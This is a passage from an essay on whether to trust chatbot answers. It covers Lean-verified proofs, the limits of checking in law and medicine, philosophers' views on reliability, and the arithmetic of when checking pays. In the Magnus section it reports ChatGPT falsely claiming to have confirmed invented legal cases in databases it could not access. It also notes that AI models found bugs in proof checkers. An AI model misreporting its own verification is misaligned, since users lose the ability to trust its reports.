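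Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy stays below 100% in real use partly because some questions have answers that nobody can determine. A model can still answer such a question. If it predicts that a furnace lining will last eleven years, it may turn out to be exactly right, but the furnace's owner cannot confirm that today.

### A proof that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months, but mathematicians had confirmed it by the next day without having to trust the model that wrote it.

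They could do this because it is a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A program runs this check and applies the same rules whether a professor or a chat model wrote the proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that Alpöge's proof met. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, because it comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own computers. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

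Each condition rules out a different way to be fooled. For example, a file could introduce the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof, and then "prove" it in one line. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

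The formal statement deserves the most attention from a human reader. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded version is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

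Lean code published with a paper doesn't always prove the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code would have had less reason to believe the result than they thought.

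The checker can also have faults. Lean relies on a *kernel*, a small program that every proof has to pass. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unasked. The usual protection is to run several checkers, in the hope that they don't share the same bug. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, including one by Breitner, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, given the standard assumptions of set theory.

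Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority, because most people who accept them haven't understood the proofs. That is true, but the authority here is a set of public programs that anyone can rerun, though doing so can take a powerful machine. Xena's author ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after the company lent a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

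### Why law and medicine have no such checker

A participant in a 2023 discussion in Lean's Zulip Chat Archive observed that hallucinations may be easier to deal with in mathematics. A program can easily check whether a lemma (a proved stepping stone) of a given name exists, but unbiased, authoritative sources on arbitrary questions are hard to get.

Suppose a client asks whether it is too late to appeal, and the rules allow 30 days from the final judgment. A program can add 30 days to a date, but it can't prove that a particular order was a final judgment or that a later motion didn't restart the 30 days. Lawyers answer those questions by reading earlier cases, which opposing lawyers may interpret differently. Sometimes nobody can be sure until a court rules, and a higher court may then reverse the ruling.

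Medicine is similar. A program can multiply a dose per kilogram by a patient's weight and compare the result with a published maximum, but nobody can prove from axioms that the drug is right for this patient. The evidence comes from trials on other people, and the patient may have a condition that those trials excluded or that nobody has mentioned.

Programmers can write some statutes and guidelines as code, and this works well for simple tax rules. A reader must then trust that the code means the same as the original text, just as a mathematician must trust that a formal statement matches the intended theorem. Terms such as "reasonable notice" make the code hard to trust, because people argue about what they mean in each new case.

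### From a rate to one answer

A reader who can't check an answer may fall back on the model's published error rate. Suppose nine in ten of the questions a firm's employees ask a model are routine, and 1% of the answers to those are false. The other questions are hard, and 41% of the answers to those are false. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41%, or 5%. An employee who relies on that figure will overestimate the risk of error on a routine question and greatly underestimate it on a hard one.

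It isn't always clear which group a question belongs to. Questions about exact fuel values are more like the coke question than questions about fuels in general are, but fewer of them have been tested. If a test included only five such questions and the model got one wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

Magnus argues that it makes no sense to give a single rate of true answers for chatbots, because the rate depends on the product, its latest update, the topic and the wording of the prompt. This is a good objection to any figure for chatbots in general, but a much weaker one to a rate for a named model on a published set of questions, as long as readers apply that rate only to similar questions.

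Even a high rate of correct answers may not be enough for knowledge. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, distinguishes reliability, a high probability of a correct result, from *safety*, which means that the result could not easily have been wrong. Someone who believes their lottery ticket has lost, only because the odds are so long, is almost certainly right. But Pritchard says they don't know it, because the belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know it, even though newspapers probably misprint results more often than any one ticket wins.

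On this view, believing a chatbot is like relying on the odds, because the answer is usually true but could easily have been false. Trusting the chatbot is therefore not enough to know the answer. Pritchard accepts that a reader can gain knowledge by adding independent support, as the second engineer did.

This verdict seems too broad, because some of a model's answers could have been different much more easily than others. A model that names Paris as the capital of France in all of a hundred attempts could not easily have named another city. The model that switched between two targets for the drug sotorasib fits Pritchard's worry much better. Odds are also what a person needs for some decisions, such as how much to pay for a lottery ticket.

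### Magnus's five methods

Readers rarely have a rate for the right group, so they judge sources in other ways. Magnus considers five and argues that each works badly on chatbots.

One way to confirm an answer is to trust an established authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has a model of how people write but no independent connection to the world they write about. He cites one of the lawyers who relied on invented cases in a 2023 court filing. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it couldn't access.

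Readers also judge an answer by whether its style and content seem plausible. A plausible style is weak evidence, because the model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. Implausible content is still a useful warning. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can see from the name that this is wrong. But plausible content, such as a heating value of 28.0, is not enough reason to accept an answer.

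A fourth method is to test a source on facts the reader already knows. (Magnus calls this "calibration", but doesn't mean the match between confidence and correctness.) ChatGPT explained the argument from inductive risk, a well-known idea in the philosophy of science, fairly well, but gave often terrible answers about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which is closely related but appears in only a handful of papers. Magnus says it would be a coincidence if a human source's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. It may not be a coincidence when the source is a chatbot, because the facts that readers tend to know and models tend to get right are both the ones many people have written about.

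The last method is to consult several sources. Disagreement between chatbots is a useful warning, so Magnus's view that asking several is little better than asking one is slightly too strong. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it, so a chatbot can help even a reader who consults traditional sources, though Magnus thinks such a reader has no need of it. An engineer who has the figure 24.8 can confirm it with one search, and a lawyer who has the name of a case can go straight to the opinion.

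Magnus asks readers to have a reason for trusting a chatbot that they can explain clearly. An answer sounding right is not enough. He does not try to prove that nobody should ever trust a chatbot. His examples come from ChatGPT as it was in 2023, and a careful test of a current model on similar questions could supply such a reason.

### Doctors and encyclopedias

One objection is that people also trust each other without checking. An article in The Conversation points out that people regularly rely on friends, strangers, experts and institutions because nobody can verify everything they hear. A patient, for example, usually can't prove that the dose a doctor recommends is right. Mallory suggests in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that trusting a bot may sometimes be more rational than trusting a person.

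People have reason to trust a doctor, however, because the doctor has a track record of passing exams and treating patients for years, often observed by colleagues. Encyclopedias have a record too. Magnus recalls that people once worried about Wikipedia much as they now worry about chatbots. Partly they just stopped worrying, but Wikipedia also changed its policies to make false information harder to add. A chatbot, by contrast, can change between two conversations without its users knowing. If it stops giving a notorious wrong answer, its developer may have improved it in general or just corrected that one answer.

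This is a difference of degree. A hospital can keep using one version of a model and test it on the hospital's own questions. The model's error rate would then be better documented than any rate most patients could find for their doctor.

Another difference is accountability. A doctor who makes a serious mistake may lose a licence or have to pay damages. *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, argues that people take responsibility and help to repair trust when they apologise, while a chatbot's apology only echoes what people say. Accountability gives people a reason to be careful and may compensate a victim, but it doesn't make a particular answer true. People can also take responsibility for a chatbot's answer, as lawyers do when they sign a brief, which gives them a strong reason to check it.

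A chatbot may not believe what it writes, but this matters less. Pritchard borrows the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because it is her job. He thinks her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out she didn't believe it, yet he accepts that they can and should rely on what she teaches, which matches what experts think. A source can therefore be worth relying on without being sincere, if there is another good reason to expect its answers to be right.

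People also make mistakes, sometimes more than models do on the same questions. GPT-4 on its own outscored the doctors in the American trial with difficult cases, and the best models in *First, Do NOHARM* made safer recommendations than general doctors. But human experts were far better than the models of 2024 at finding the paper that a passage cites.

In the medical comparisons, doctors and models worked from the same complete written cases. A doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient and ask about something the patient forgot to mention, so these results don't show who would do better there. Doctors also made errors on the written cases, so it is fairer to compare a chatbot with whatever the reader would otherwise use than with a doctor who never errs. That alternative may be a specialist, a rushed generalist or a guess.

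### How far to check

Readers can't check everything, so they have to decide which checks are worth the cost. Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong answer would cost $2,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × $2,000, or $100. A $60 check that catches 80% of errors would reduce that loss by $80, so it is worth $20 more than it costs.

If *p* is the chance of error, *d* the share of errors that the check catches, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the check, the check pays when

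$$p\,d\,L > c$$

In this example, the check pays for itself if the chance of error is above 60/(0.8 × 2,000), or 3.75%. If the loss were $1 million, the check would pay for itself above about 1 in 13,000, which is why it makes sense to look up a drug dose even when the model is very rarely wrong.

The expected loss after the first check is only $20, so a second $60 check would cost more than it could save. If the first check also wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, and each false alarm costs $200 to resolve, the average cost rises by $9.50 and the gain from checking falls from $20 to $10.50.

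Some answers can't be checked, but the reader may be able to reduce the loss a wrong answer would cause. A company buying coke, for example, could agree to pay according to the heating value it measures on delivery. If the chance of a loss were 5%, and this agreement cut the possible loss from $2,000 to $1,000, it would save $50 on average, even if no one confirmed the chatbot's figure.

In practice the 5% is itself uncertain. The table shows what the $60 check is worth if the true chance is something else.

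| True chance of error | Loss avoided | Gain after paying for the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $16 | −$44 |
| 2% | $32 | −$28 |
| 5% | $80 | $20 |
| 8% | $128 | $68 |
| 41% | $656 | $596 |

If the 5% came from a test in which 10 of 200 answers were false, the margin of error would be about 3 points. The check would lose $28 if the true chance were 2% and gain $68 if it were 8%. If the reader considers these equally likely, the average chance is still 5% and the average gain is still $20, so the check is worth buying. An imprecise estimate doesn't change the decision unless it also shifts the average.

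The estimated chance of error can change a lot depending on how likely the question is to be hard. In the firm with the two groups of questions, one in ten is hard. An employee who thinks a particular question has a one in five chance of being hard should put the chance of error at 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 41%, or 9%, and the check then gains $84. If the question has only a one in fifty chance of being hard, the chance of error is 1.8% and the check isn't worth buying. A reader with no idea of the error rate should lean towards checking, because an unnecessary check wastes at most $60, while skipping a necessary one can cost far more.

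The firm could also sort the questions by difficulty before checking any answers. Checking every answer gains it an average of $20 per question. Checking only the answers to hard questions, which are one in ten, gains $596 for each, or about $60 when averaged over all questions. The firm could therefore spend up to the difference, about $40 per question, on finding out which ones are hard.
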